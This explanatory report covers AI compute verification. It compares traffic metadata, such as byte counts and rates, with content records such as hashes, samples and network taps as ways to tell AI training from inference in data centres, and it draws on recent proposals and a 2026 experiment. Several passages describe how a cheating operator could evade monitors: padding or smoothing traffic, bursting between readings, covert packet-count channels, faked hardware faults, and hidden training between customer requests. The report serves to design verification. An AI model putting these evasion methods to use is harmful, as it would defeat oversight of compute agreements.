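# Traffic Metadata and Traffic Content in AI Compute Verification

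## AI data centres, their network traffic and the parties to verification

AI compute verification means checking what the owner of an AI data centre does with its chips. The field is young and consists mostly of proposals and small prototypes. In its literature, the prover is the party that runs the data centre and wants to show that it follows some rule. The verifier is the party that checks, and may be an auditor, a regulator or a rival state. The relevant chips are accelerators, such as GPUs and TPUs, which do most AI computation.

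A prover might agree to let the verifier put a device on a cable that joins two groups of accelerators. The device could count the bytes that pass and measure their rate, or it could store the bytes, or a fingerprint of them, so that someone can check later what they were. A count is easy to collect and reveals little. A stored record might let the verifier establish which model ran and on what inputs, but someone would then have to handle data that the prover has strong reasons to protect.

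### Provers, verifiers and what they fear

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They reasoned that no company or country wants to slow down alone. Each would need evidence that the others had slowed down too. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether anyone can verify it.

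Verification is hardest in a treaty between rivals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest reading their work as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, also designs for an arms-control-like agreement between rival states. Each state in such a treaty is prover at home and verifier abroad, so it fears both false readings from the devices that measure its rival and espionage or sabotage through the devices installed on its own territory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that both sides use the same simple, open-source device designs and take apart a random sample of the devices.

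Some proposals are less demanding. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power, for example between research and serving customers, and that third-party auditors verify the reports. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes a protocol in which the prover installs the verifier's monitoring software on its own machines. In the lightest version, the only assurance that the figures are accurate and complete is the prover's word. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that a prover in control of the whole measuring chain could easily fake the result. That risk may be tolerable when a company is building confidence with its own government, but the protocol would provide very little assurance between rival states.

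### What training and inference send over the network

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, accelerators run tokens through the model's layers to predict the next token. Inference, the everyday use of a finished model, consists of forward passes that turn a prompt into an answer.

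Training adds a backward pass. The accelerators compare the prediction with the text that actually followed, then work back through the layers to calculate how a small change to each weight would have changed the error. These values are called gradients. Each weight has one, so a full set is about as large as the model itself.

A single copy of a large model would take far too long to train, so developers run many copies side by side, each on its own share of the data. After every step the copies hold different gradients, and an operation called all-reduce averages them. With N copies and gradient sets g₁ to g_N, every copy ends up with (g₁ + … + g_N) / N, makes the same update and so stays identical to the others. To take part, a copy must send at least one full set of gradients per step and receive another. Without compression, the average traffic in each direction is therefore at least:

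parameters × bytes per gradient ÷ seconds per step

Scher and Thiergart calculated this for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. For most of its training, each copy of the model occupied a group of 128 H100 accelerators. At two bytes per gradient, a full set of gradients is about 810 gigabytes (GB). They estimated that each step took 6.2 seconds, so each group had to move about 131 GB per second in each direction.

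Model copies that only do inference have no gradients to average, and one copy's answers do not depend on another's, so only tokens have to cross into or out of a group. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify any one of them. Scher and Thiergart scaled a published rate of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 GPUs up to 128 GPUs and estimated 85 kilobytes (KB) per second, about 1.5 million times less than the gradient traffic. They name the scaling step as a major source of error, but even a large error would still leave a wide gap.

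Training and answering customers both also produce heavy traffic in activations, the intermediate results that accelerators constantly pass each other when they hold one copy of a model between them. A large model does not fit on one accelerator; at 16-bit precision, Llama 405B does not fit even on a server with eight H100s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put the number of accelerators sharing a copy at dozens to the low hundreds. A cable in the middle of such a group is busy whether the group is training or answering customers. The contrast between gradients and tokens shows up on the cables between groups that are each big enough to hold a whole copy.

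All this describes pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict a large amount of text. Reinforcement learning, which often follows, involves a lot of inference and comparatively little updating of weights, so the contrast is less clear there.

### From the chip to the edge of the site

At the lowest level of a data centre's network, an accelerator exchanges data with its own memory and, over links such as Nvidia's NVLink, with neighbouring accelerators. Each server holds several accelerators, servers sit in racks, and operators connect racks into pods. Baker and colleagues put the bandwidth of a single chip's links at terabytes per second, and that of the links between servers and racks at around 100 GB per second.

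A node is a server, or a tightly linked group of accelerators, that the parties treat as one unit. The parties choose its size. Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume 72 GPUs in their estimate of inference traffic, while Scher and Thiergart, who use the term "pod", assume 128. The boundary is where the verifier measures or records, and it may run around a node, a rack, a pod or the whole site.

Network engineers also sort traffic by direction. North-south traffic passes between the data centre and the outside world, and east-west traffic passes between machines inside it. A customer's prompt is north-south traffic, while an all-reduce among the nodes of one site is entirely east-west and need not reach the site's outer connection. A verifier who counted bytes only at that connection could therefore miss a very large training run inside the building. At every level, traffic that stays inside the measured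 boundary is missing from both the count and the record.

Moving the boundary inwards exposes more traffic but makes the engineering harder. Baker and colleagues explain that intercepting data at the level of the chip would require modifying or replacing cutting-edge links that are partly proprietary, and memory that shares a package with the processor. Network cards and switches between servers follow more open specifications and come as separate modules, so they are much easier to adapt, but less of the traffic is visible from them.

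North-south limits do have a separate use in security. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point to a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt to restrict or monitor the data leaving a data centre, so that stealing a model's weights would take a very long time. Anthropic has adopted limits of this kind. East-west limits rely on a similar principle, since weights and gradients are both far larger than tokens, but the thresholds differ. Scher and Thiergart observe that if copying a full set of gradients took ten hours, that might be enough to deter a developer from training across pods. A ten-hour delay would not protect weights against theft, however.

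### Levels of observation

A device at the boundary can keep more or less of what passes. From least to most, the options are these.

| Observation | What the device keeps | What the verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Total bytes | A running sum for each link and direction | Whether more data crossed than the declared work should need |
| Rate over time | The same sum, read at intervals | Whether traffic was steady, bursty or periodic |
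| Packet sizes, timing and addresses | A line for each packet, without its contents | Which machines exchanged data, and in what rhythm |
| Hashes of content | A short fingerprint of each stretch of data | Whether data produced later matches what crossed |
| Sampled content | A random selection of the data | What the selected exchanges contained |
| Full log | All the data | What every exchange contained |

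The first three rows are traffic metadata, meaning facts about a communication other than its contents. Encrypting the contents does not by itself hide the metadata. How much the metadata reveals depends on how finely the device measures. For instance, the monitor in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's 2026 bandwidth experiment took a reading every 15 seconds. An exchange of gradients lasts milliseconds, so their graphs showed a rapid series of bursts as a level line.

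Hashes belong with content, although they disclose almost nothing about the data they are computed from. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the data yields a very different string, and in practice nobody can recover the data from the string unless they could have guessed it. Giving the verifier a hash commits the prover to the data. If the verifier later asks for the data, the prover cannot substitute something more innocent, because the substitute would give a different hash.

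A full log of the traffic on a fast link is nearly impossible to keep. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds for each tapped link. They conclude that a working system would need heavy random sampling, processing on the spot, or both. Encryption is a further obstacle, because without the keys even a perfect copy of the traffic is of little help in working out which model ran.

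Current proposals divide over whether to use totals and rates or hashes, samples and logs. Sarbakysh and Moskvin draw a similar line. An interconnect limit, which caps how fast nodes may exchange data, relies on the amount and rate of communication alone, while a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link, is typically used to collect and analyse the traffic's content. Packet details fall between the two because they are still metadata, but a list of which machines communicated with each other, and when, reveals much more than a total.

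### The origin of the two proposals

The interconnect limit goes back to the "Fixed Set", a term Gabriel Kulp and colleagues used in 2024. A Fixed Set is a small number of chips that have fast links to one another but are built to be hard to network with other chips. Because the restriction is built in at the factory, it doesn't apply to chips already in use.

Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction out of the chip and into the networking equipment, which operators can retrofit. Accelerators within a pod keep their fast links, while a physical switch sets the pod's connection to everything outside to either a very low speed, such as 1 megabit per second, or a normal one, such as 400 gigabits per second. Cameras and occasional inspections confirm the switch's position. Inspectors have to enter the building, but they don't need to see any code, weights or training data.

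The 1-megabit figure comes from a calculation that Scher and Thiergart call illustrative. They started from the 131 GB per second that Llama's gradients required. They then considered low-communication training, in which groups of accelerators exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Assuming a hundredfold saving from each of these two techniques, training would need 13.1 MB per second. They set the cap at 125 KB per second, or 1 megabit per second, to make even this kind of training about a hundred times slower. Inference needs 85 KB per second, so it still fits under the cap, but without much to spare. The assumed savings shrink the gap between training and inference from a millionfold to about 150-fold, and the main uncertainty about the method is how much further the gap could shrink. A permanent cap would also be unworkable, because loading Llama onto a pod would take about 75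 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let the operator switch to full speed periodically, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Network taps entered the discussion as part of a larger scheme. Baker and colleagues, a group that includes Kulp, set out six layers of verification, each of which should eventually be able to verify compliance without the others:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. network taps
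3. analog sensors, which measure such things as power draw
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. the work of national intelligence agencies

Taps in this scheme record random samples of the data that passes between parts of a cluster, and trusted computers compare the samples with what the prover has declared. The aim is to confirm that the declared work took place as described and that the cluster ran no large undeclared job. The scheme is far more ambitious than an interconnect limit, but also further from completion. Baker and colleagues describe its central step, showing from the recorded data that a cluster ran only the declared code, as an unsolved problem.

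Both approaches appear in plans for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals and found that five restrict bandwidth or latency. Four include off-chip verification, which covers analog sensors as well as taps, and three include both. None of this equipment helps with a data centre the verifier does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten treat finding hidden facilities as a separate problem, and expect it to be the first to become intractable as dangerous training requires fewer chips.

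In a known facility, the same cable can have both a bandwidth limit and a tap, and the limit reduces how much data from the tap has to be stored. At 1 megabit per second, a link carries at most about 11 GB a day in each direction. A one-terabyte drive, which an unrestricted link would fill within seconds, could then hold a complete copy of three months of one-way traffic.

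## How much information a traffic count carries

Byte counts taken every 15 seconds for three months on a link capped at 1 megabit per second would fit in less than 2 MB, while the traffic itself would take up about a terabyte. The counts leave out almost everything in the traffic, but they can still be enough to answer some questions with near certainty. We can identify those questions using information theory and statistics.

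### Workload, transcript and counts

Let W be the workload, meaning what the accelerators did. The verifier does not know W, so it treats W as random. Let T be the transcript, which records every byte that crossed the boundary and when it crossed. Let M be the series of counts. A monitor obtains M by counting the bytes in each interval, so M = f(T), where f is the counting operation. The transcript determines the counts, but a great many transcripts give the same counts.

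Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. A quantity with K equally likely values has an entropy of log₂ K bits, and less if some values are likelier than others. The mutual information between workload and counts is the average drop in the verifier's uncertainty about W on seeing M:

I(W;M) = H(W) − H(W|M)

Here H(W|M) is the uncertainty that remains. Since the workload affects the counts only through the transcript, a theorem called the data processing inequality applies:

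I(W;M) ≤ I(W;T)

Processing the transcript cannot yield more information about the workload than the transcript contains. The transcript determines the counts, so a verifier who has the transcript learns nothing new from the counts, and a verifier with both knows at least as much as one with only the counts. The counts carry as much information about the workload as the transcript does when they keep everything in the transcript that bears on the workload.

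The size of the readings sets another ceiling. If one reading can show at most B bytes, it takes one of B + 1 values, from 0 to B. For n readings, therefore:

I(W;M) ≤ H(M) ≤ n · log₂(B + 1)

Inference traffic in the tests by Sarbakysh and Moskvin averaged about 10 KB per second. The table applies the formula, with their 15-second readings, to three links: one capped at 10 KB per second, one capped at 1 MB per second, and an uncapped 100-gigabit link like theirs.

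| Most the link can carry | Bytes in 15 seconds | Most bits in one reading | Most bits in the traffic itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB per second | 150,000 | 17.2 | 1.2 million |
| 1 MB per second | 15 million | 23.8 | 120 million |
| 12.5 GB per second | 187.5 billion | 37.4 | 1.5 trillion |

The hundredfold increase in traffic from the first row to the second adds less than 7 bits to the reading. The 17-bit figure holds only if 10 KB per second is the maximum. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, that rate was an average with spikes above it, so the upper limit for their own readings was about 37 bits.

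More frequent readings carry more information in total. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) work out an extreme case in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which designs a device to hash all traffic at the edge of a site. On a 100-gigabit link, up to 625,000 packets of 200 bytes fit into 10 milliseconds. A prover who wanted to smuggle out a message could send about 19 bits in each 10-millisecond window by varying the number of packets, without using their contents. Over 15 seconds, that adds up to about 29,000 bits, compared with 37 bits for a single byte count covering the same period.

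Ordinary traffic carries far less information about the workload than these ceilings allow. Much of the variation in an inference server's readings reflects how many customers sent prompts, and the verifier can learn little from it about what the accelerators were running.

### Why a few bits can be enough

A verifier often needs to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a node took part in a large training run. The answer contains at most one bit of information, so a 17-bit reading can hold it. Whether it does depends on how much the counts from training and inference overlap.

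Suppose inference produces readings with probability distribution P₀ and training produces them with distribution P₁. Any test amounts to choosing a set A of readings that will raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is then P₀(A), and the rate of missed training runs is 1 − P₁(A). Their sum is:

1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A))

The verifier's best choice is the set that makes the difference in brackets as large as possible, which means raising the alarm at exactly those readings that are likelier under training than under inference. Statisticians call this largest difference the total variation distance, or TV. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. Bates and Tecchio (2024), in the lecture notes *6.S951 Modern Mathematical Statistics Fall 2024*, state the result as a theorem:

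smallest possible sum of the two error rates = 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

At one extreme, training and inference differ about 100,000-fold in average traffic volume, as they did in one of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's comparisons. Excluding the initial loading of the model, the two ranges do not overlap, so the distance is 1, the error sum is 0, and any threshold in the gap separates training from inference. The verifier needs only one bit, whether the reading is above or below the threshold, and a full log would not help answer this question.

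At the other extreme, a prover may declare model A but serve model B, with the same number of tokens going in and out at the same times. The counts then have the same distribution whichever model is running, so the distance is 0 and the error sum is 1. A verifier would do equally well by tossing a coin, with a one-half chance of each error. More readings don't help, because I(W;M) is zero however long the series. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accordingly include distinguishing one model's inference from another's in their list of things that interconnect limits cannot do.

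In practice, two models are unlikely to produce tokens at exactly the same rate. One may be wordier or slower than the other, and a verifier who knew both well might notice. But the prover could hide such differences with padding or delays. The transcript carries more information about which model ran, since it contains the prompts and answers, which depend on the model.

Most cases lie between the extremes. Bates and Tecchio calculate the distance for two bell curves of equal width. The smallest error sum is about 0.13 when the averages are three standard deviations apart, 0.62 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.96 when they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, which is hardly better than guessing.

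A verifier can detect a small difference by taking more readings. Kandasamy, Jia and Yang (2024) point out in *Le Cam's Method* that, for a series of readings, the verifier should compare the joint distributions of the whole series. If the readings are independent and follow bell curves, n of them separate the two hypotheses as well as a single reading would if the averages were √n times further apart. With a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, 2,500 readings are as good as one reading with a difference of five standard deviations, where the error sum is about 0.01. At 15 seconds each, that takes about ten and a half hours. Real readings are not independent, since a busy afternoon raises hundreds of them together, so the verifier would probably need longer.

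### When the prover chooses the traffic

So far each activity has had one fixed distribution of counts. But a prover who knows about the monitor may run a job in whichever way looks most innocent. The verifier must then consider the set of distributions that permitted work can produce and the set that forbidden work can produce.

*A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) gives the rule for this situation. Its basic form, which goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam, is enough for byte counts because they are whole numbers. The smallest error sum that a test can guarantee is again 1 minus a total variation distance, but the distance is now between the two sets, after each is enlarged to include all mixtures of its members. This error sum can therefore be large even when typical training and typical inference differ widely, if the least conspicuous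 forbidden job is close to the permitted ones.

Mixtures of permitted jobs count because the prover can choose between jobs at random. Suppose one permitted job always gives a reading of 0, another always gives 10, and a forbidden job gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. If only one of the permitted jobs were possible, the verifier could do better than guess. But an honest prover who tossed a coin to choose between them would produce the same distribution of readings as the forbidden job, so no test of a single reading can guarantee an error sum below 1.

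*Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (Modak, Bakshi and colleagues, 2025) studies an adversary who sees all past readings before choosing the distribution of the next one, and a tester who can keep taking readings until confident. Each hypothesis gives the adversary a set of distributions to choose from. If the two sets do not overlap, both error rates fall exponentially with the number of readings, at a rate that depends on the closest pair of distributions between the sets. If they do overlap, the adversary can keep choosing distributions that belong to both, and more readings do not help the tester tell the hypotheses apart.

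The parties can help the verifier by agreeing to narrow what counts as permitted traffic. An honest prover usually has no reason to resemble a cheat, so it could accept, for instance, an upper threshold on volume. A prover who was training could then no longer explain heavy traffic as padding. It would have to reduce its training traffic, and padding only adds traffic. How little traffic a large training run can manage with is an open question, and low-communication training methods are designed to lower that amount.

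### Measuring and limiting

A cap restricts what the prover can send, while a monitor lets the prover send anything and gives the verifier evidence to interpret. If a device lets through at most R bytes per second, at most R·t bytes cross in t seconds, regardless of their content or encoding. This guarantee involves no probability distributions or error rates, but it depends on the device working as intended and on there being no other path for the data.

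One of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's alarms went off when traffic, read every 15 seconds, exceeded 1 MB per second. They acknowledge that an adversary could evade this alarm by sending a burst between readings, at least until the accumulated total set off another alarm at 2 GB in an hour. A hard cap of 1 MB per second would block the burst regardless of how often traffic was sampled.

Their reported results come from alarms, not from training under an enforced cap. Still, for conventional methods, a simple calculation supports their view that a 1 MB cap would keep training from finishing in a reasonable time. Llama 3.1 405B's 810 GB of gradients would take more than nine days to cross such a link, while a whole step in the original training run took an estimated 6.2 seconds.

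A cap does not limit how many operations the accelerators inside the boundary can perform, so a node behind a slow link can still train any model that fits within it. To conclude from a count of at most R·t bytes that no large training run took place, the verifier must also assume that such a run would have required more than R·t bytes to cross the boundary. Scher and Thiergart say that their 1-megabit limit does not account for future training methods.

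### Is there a proven minimum for training?

A mathematical lower bound on communication would be a firmer basis for a cap than a survey of known methods. Such bounds exist, but they are far too low for the purpose.

Alistarh and Korhonen (2020), in *Towards Tight Communication Lower Bounds for Distributed Optimisation*, consider N machines and a model with d parameters. Each machine holds its own function, which can be thought of as measuring how badly a given choice of parameters fits that machine's share of the data. Together the machines must find parameters that bring the sum of the functions to within ε of its minimum. Alistarh and Korhonen prove that, under mild conditions on the sizes of these quantities, the total number of bits sent must be at least of the order of

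N · d · log(βd / Nε)

where β describes how sharply the summed function curves. The result holds for any algorithm and any amount of computation on each machine, even if only one machine has to learn the answer.

The proof uses functions shaped like bowls, each with a single lowest point. The parameters that minimise the sum of these functions are the average of the N lowest points. Someone who knew that average accurately, and all the lowest points but one, could calculate the missing one. The machines' messages must therefore have carried enough information to determine each machine's point. Describing a point in d dimensions to the necessary accuracy takes on the order of d · log(βd / Nε) bits.

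This amounts to roughly one message the size of the model per machine for the entire run. Conventional training sends about that much at every step, and a 90-day run with 6.2-second steps would have about 1.25 million steps. The theorem therefore does not rule out training with around a millionth of the conventional traffic, but it does not show that anyone can find a method for doing so. Arjevani and Shamir (2015), in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization*, had noted a similar weakness in an earlier bound. Just writing down a d-dimensional answer takes about as many bits as that bound requires, so the bound does not help determine how many rounds of communication the machines need.

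Larger bounds tend to come with conditions that a cheat could ignore. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) cites a classic result by Tsitsiklis and Luo, which shows that machines need on the order of d² bits if they must always send numbers in full, to a given precision. Without that condition, the same argument gives only d bits.

Alistarh and Korhonen's bound also assumes that each machine has data the others lack. A prover could copy the same training data to every node in advance, perhaps during one of the full-speed periods that Scher and Thiergart would allow for loading models. Any node with enough memory could then, in principle, carry out the whole run alone without sending any data, though it would take far longer. A bound that allows unlimited local computation therefore cannot rule out training on shared data. A bound suited to a treaty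 would have to state how much the nodes must communicate to finish a run within a set time, such as a year.

Until someone proves such a bound, the case for any particular cap depends on what known methods can achieve, and those methods keep improving. In *SPICE* (2026), for example, copies of a 134-million-parameter model exchanged only part of their parameters and reached a 6% lower validation loss in the same time over 1-gigabit links. Those links still have a thousand times the bandwidth of a 1-megabit cap.

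### What a hash adds

A hash is also a function of the transcript, so the data processing inequality applies to it. The SHA-256 hash function outputs 256 bits for any input. Unlike a count, the hash of a long transcript is of no use by itself, since the verifier cannot determine even the volume of traffic from it.

The hash commits the prover to every bit of the record, and it becomes useful once the prover hands over a record to compare with it. A stored count would be a much weaker check, because it commits the prover only to the record's length, and a false record of the right length is easy to make.

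The verifier can check the record without seeing it. In a design by Cankaya and colleagues, which has not yet been demonstrated in a working system, the verifier picks a hash and the prover sends the matching data to a separate, secure facility. Computers there recompute the hash and rerun the work. If the verifier receives only "pass" or "fail", each check discloses at most one bit beyond the hash.

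The secrecy of a hash depends on how hard the data is to guess. Cankaya and colleagues give the example of a hash that covers a single token in a standard wrapper. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the choice of token amounts to fewer than 18 bits, so the 256-bit hash contains enough information to identify it. A verifier could find the token by hashing all 200,000 possibilities. For longer passages, they estimate that one specialised chip could search every sequence of nearly four tokens in a month, or about seven tokens if only 1,000 continuations were plausible at each point. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message, or computing each hash over many packets.

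### Work that leaves no trace

Even the complete transcript T carries no information about computation that doesn't affect it. For example, a node could train a small model between customers' requests, keep the weights in its own memory, and answer the customers exactly as it otherwise would. If V stands for this hidden job, then T does not depend on V, so I(V;T) = 0. Every count, hash or sample taken from T also carries zero information about V, by the data processing inequality.

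Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit for taps at the edge of a site. Their design aims to keep the results of covert work from getting out, rather than to prevent the work directly. A small enough result might still escape. A prover could signal about 13 bits by faking a hardware failure to cut off a response of up to 8,000 tokens at a chosen point, and this would look like an ordinary fault in the log.

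To detect this kind of work, the verifier needs information from outside the transcript, such as how much computation the accelerators could have done in that time. If rerunning the declared work shows that it would have used nearly all of that capacity, little was left for a hidden job.

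## Telling training from inference by the volume of traffic

With conventional training methods, gradient traffic is far heavier than token traffic. A verifier who bases a rule on this difference still has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on the model, the hardware, where the traffic is measured and the format in which the tokens travel.

### The arithmetic for a 671-billion-parameter model

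Sarbakysh and Moskvin work through the case of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per gradient, a full set of gradients comes to:

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 1.342 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.342 terabytes (TB)

Step times vary widely, but Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10 seconds as a reasonable order of magnitude. If one set goes each way during a 10-second step, the link has to carry about 134 GB per second in each direction.

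For inference, they assume 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, which is towards the top of what the research firm SemiAnalysis measured for this model. At two bytes per token, a node of 72 GPUs needs:

72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 1.44 × 10⁶ bytes per second, or about 1.4 MB per second

Training therefore needs about 93,000 times as much traffic as inference. Both figures are rough, but a tenfold error in either would still leave a wide gap.

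Now suppose a device caps the link at 1 MB per second. One uncompressed set of gradients would take 1.342 million seconds, or about 15.5 days, to cross, so only 23 steps would fit in a year. But the cap is also slightly too low for inference. A 72-GPU node running at the assumed speed would have to slow down by about 30% or compress its tokens further.

Scher and Thiergart found a wider gap, a factor of 1.5 million, for Llama 3.1 405B. Their gradient traffic of 131 GB per second is almost the same as Sarbakysh and Moskvin's, so the difference comes from the token rates. Scher and Thiergart assumed about 310 tokens per second per GPU, based on Meta's published figures, which is roughly a thirtieth of the rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin use for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its weights for each token and so runs much faster for its size.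 Under Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB per second, a 72-GPU node could handle only about 870 tokens per second per GPU. That is enough for the Llama rate but far below the DeepSeek-R1 rate, so a cap that suits one generation of models can be far too tight for the next.

These numbers could be lower. Scher and Thiergart expect that operators could compress tokens to less than one bit each, so even the fast DeepSeek node would need under 90 KB per second. They also suggest separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic. In the published Llama figures, GPUs output about a fifth as many tokens per second as they took in, so a 128-GPU pod would send about 17 KB per second. Because gradients have to travel both ways, a tight limit on outgoing traffic would obstruct training even if the incoming limit were generous.

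### The experiment of July 2026

Sarbakysh and Moskvin also tested the idea on hardware, using two Microsoft Azure nodes with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. A single 100-gigabit Ethernet link connected the nodes and could carry 12.5 GB per second each way. Within a node, the GPUs exchanged data at about 32 GB per second, roughly a twentieth of the speed of the NVLink connections common in production clusters.

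A small program on each node read the network card's counters and sent the readings to a database every 15 seconds. It tracked bytes and packets between the nodes, bytes between the GPUs within a node, and a running total of bytes sent. Most of the published graphs show five-minute averages, each covering about 20 readings.

The training runs fine-tuned two existing models. One was Llama 3.1 8B, trained for 400 steps on C4, a public collection of web text, and the other was Mixtral 3.7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Both runs split the model's weights across all four GPUs, so the GPUs had to fetch missing weights from each other in every forward pass and combine gradients in every backward pass.

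In the inference tests, Llama 2 70B answered written instructions in up to 1,024 tokens each, Stable Diffusion XL made 1024 × 1024 images from short captions, and Wan2.2 made videos of about five seconds. The traffic between nodes, excluding the initial loading of each model, was as follows.

| Workload | Model | Traffic between nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B and Mixtral 3.7B | 2 to 3 GB per second on average; about 1 GB per second in a separate comparison |
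| Text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 KB per second on average, with brief spikes |
| Images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks of about 700 KB per second |
| Video | Wan2.2 | Less than for images, in widely spaced bursts |

Video generation produced less traffic than image generation, even though a video file is larger than a picture, because a video takes so much computation that the node spends most of its time computing and has little to send. Image generation came closest to training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the gap between them as roughly an order of magnitude, but in their own figures, training traffic was about 3,000 to 4,000 times higher.

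Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their alarm thresholds of 1 MB per second and 2 GB per hour largely by eye from these graphs, and they present the thresholds as specific to their models and cluster. Training set off the alarms, and so did a training run with DiLoCo, a low-communication method.

For steady traffic, the hourly threshold is stricter than the rate threshold. Traffic at 1 MB per second adds up to 3.6 GB in an hour, but the hourly threshold allows an average of only about 556 KB per second. A node that sent generated images at a constant 700 KB per second would stay below the rate threshold but exceed the hourly one, because it would send 2.5 GB in an hour. In the test, the images came in bursts, and the quiet periods between them lowered the average. A busy commercial image service might have no quiet periods, and it would then set off a false alarm.

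The hourly threshold does, however, catch bursts between readings. At 2 GB per hour, sending one full set of gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model would take 28 days, no matter how the prover scheduled the traffic.

It is uncertain how far these results carry over to a real data centre. All the models were small enough to run on one or two GPUs, so inference never had to pass activations between nodes. Production systems often spread one model over dozens of GPUs and many nodes. The load was also light, with the text model receiving one query every two seconds in the comparison of text, images and video. Heavier use would raise its traffic roughly in proportion, and a hundred times the average text traffic would reach the 1 MB threshold.

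Sarbakysh and Moskvin also left out much of what accelerators do in practice, including research experiments, which take up a significant share of chip time, and non-AI work such as weather simulation. They did not test common ways of speeding up inference, such as reusing stored intermediate results. So the experiment is good evidence that ordinary training and ordinary inference look very different on a small cluster, but weaker evidence for any particular threshold.

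A monitor with finer time resolution would show the rhythm of the traffic as well as its volume. *AMD Instinct™ Network Traffic, Congestion Trends, and Harmonics in Scale-Out Networks* (Varble and Soundar, 2026) explains that GPUs in a training run all finish computing at about the same time, exchange data at the full speed of their links, and then leave the network almost idle until the next exchange. If the test runs followed this pattern, an average of 2 GB per second would mean the link was busy only about a sixth of the time. Customer requests arrive much more irregularly.

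This rhythm might help a verifier recognise training at volumes where the thresholds are ambiguous, but a prover could smooth out the bursts and have an innocent reason for doing so. Synchronised bursts cause congestion, and Varble and Soundar, who write for the chip maker AMD, plan to explore ways of breaking up the synchronisation to improve efficiency.

### How placement and format change the limit

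Two bytes per token is a reasonable figure for a link that carries bare tokens, but a customer's connection carries much more data per token. Many services send each token as soon as the model produces it, wrapped in text that identifies the model, the time and the request. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya gives an example from OpenAI's streaming format in which the word "Hello" takes up 228 characters.

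Cankaya uses this to estimate the traffic between the outside world and a unit of 256 GPUs. DeepSeek has published a rate of about 14,800 output tokens per second for a server with eight GPUs. If 26 of the unit's 32 servers write answers while the other six read prompts, the unit produces about 385,000 tokens per second. Rounding the wrapper up to 250 bytes gives:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB per second

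The same tokens at two bytes each would need only 0.77 MB per second, 1/125 of the wrapped traffic. A 72-GPU share of the wrapped traffic would be 27 MB per second, far above a 1 MB threshold. The operator could avoid the problem by adding the wrappers on a separate server outside the node's boundary. The verifier would then have to ensure that the link to that server carried only the tokens.

Cankaya estimates that the combined traffic of all nodes at the edge of a data centre with 200,000 GPUs is about 600 gigabits, or 75 GB, per second. A limit that allows this much traffic would provide more than half of what one node needs to exchange gradients for the 671-billion-parameter model at every step. With a modest reduction in gradient traffic, a node could exchange gradients with another site without exceeding the limit. A tight limit therefore has to be applied close to the accelerators.

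The boundary must also enclose too few accelerators to run a whole frontier training run. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000, and Cankaya warns that an entire frontier run could take place inside one pod without its traffic crossing a boundary drawn around the pod.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* starts by estimating how much traffic a busy inference pod might legitimately need. The company proposes to put a traffic shaper, a device that holds traffic to a set rate, on the outside link of each 72-GPU pod. In an appendix that Claude generated, the pod serves a 6-trillion-parameter model and reads at most 450,000 tokens per second. As text, this is about 1.8 MB per second, or 5 to 6 MB per second allowing for wrappers and encryption. Prompts full of images could raise this to 30 to 60 MB per second.

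Lucid Computing recommends a cap of 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute, so that the cap is at least twice what the heaviest mix would need. The appendix allows much less for wrappers than Cankaya does, but the cap is high enough to cover the difference. At 250 bytes per token, the pod's estimated 100,000 output tokens per second would use 25 MB per second.

The table applies the three proposed limits to the 671-billion-parameter model and a 72-GPU node, with two bytes per token and per gradient.

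| Limit in each direction | Proposed by | Time to send one set of gradients | Most tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB per second | Scher and Thiergart | 124 days | 870 |
| 1 MB per second | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 15.5 days | 6,900 |
| 125 MB per second | Lucid Computing | 3 hours | 870,000 |

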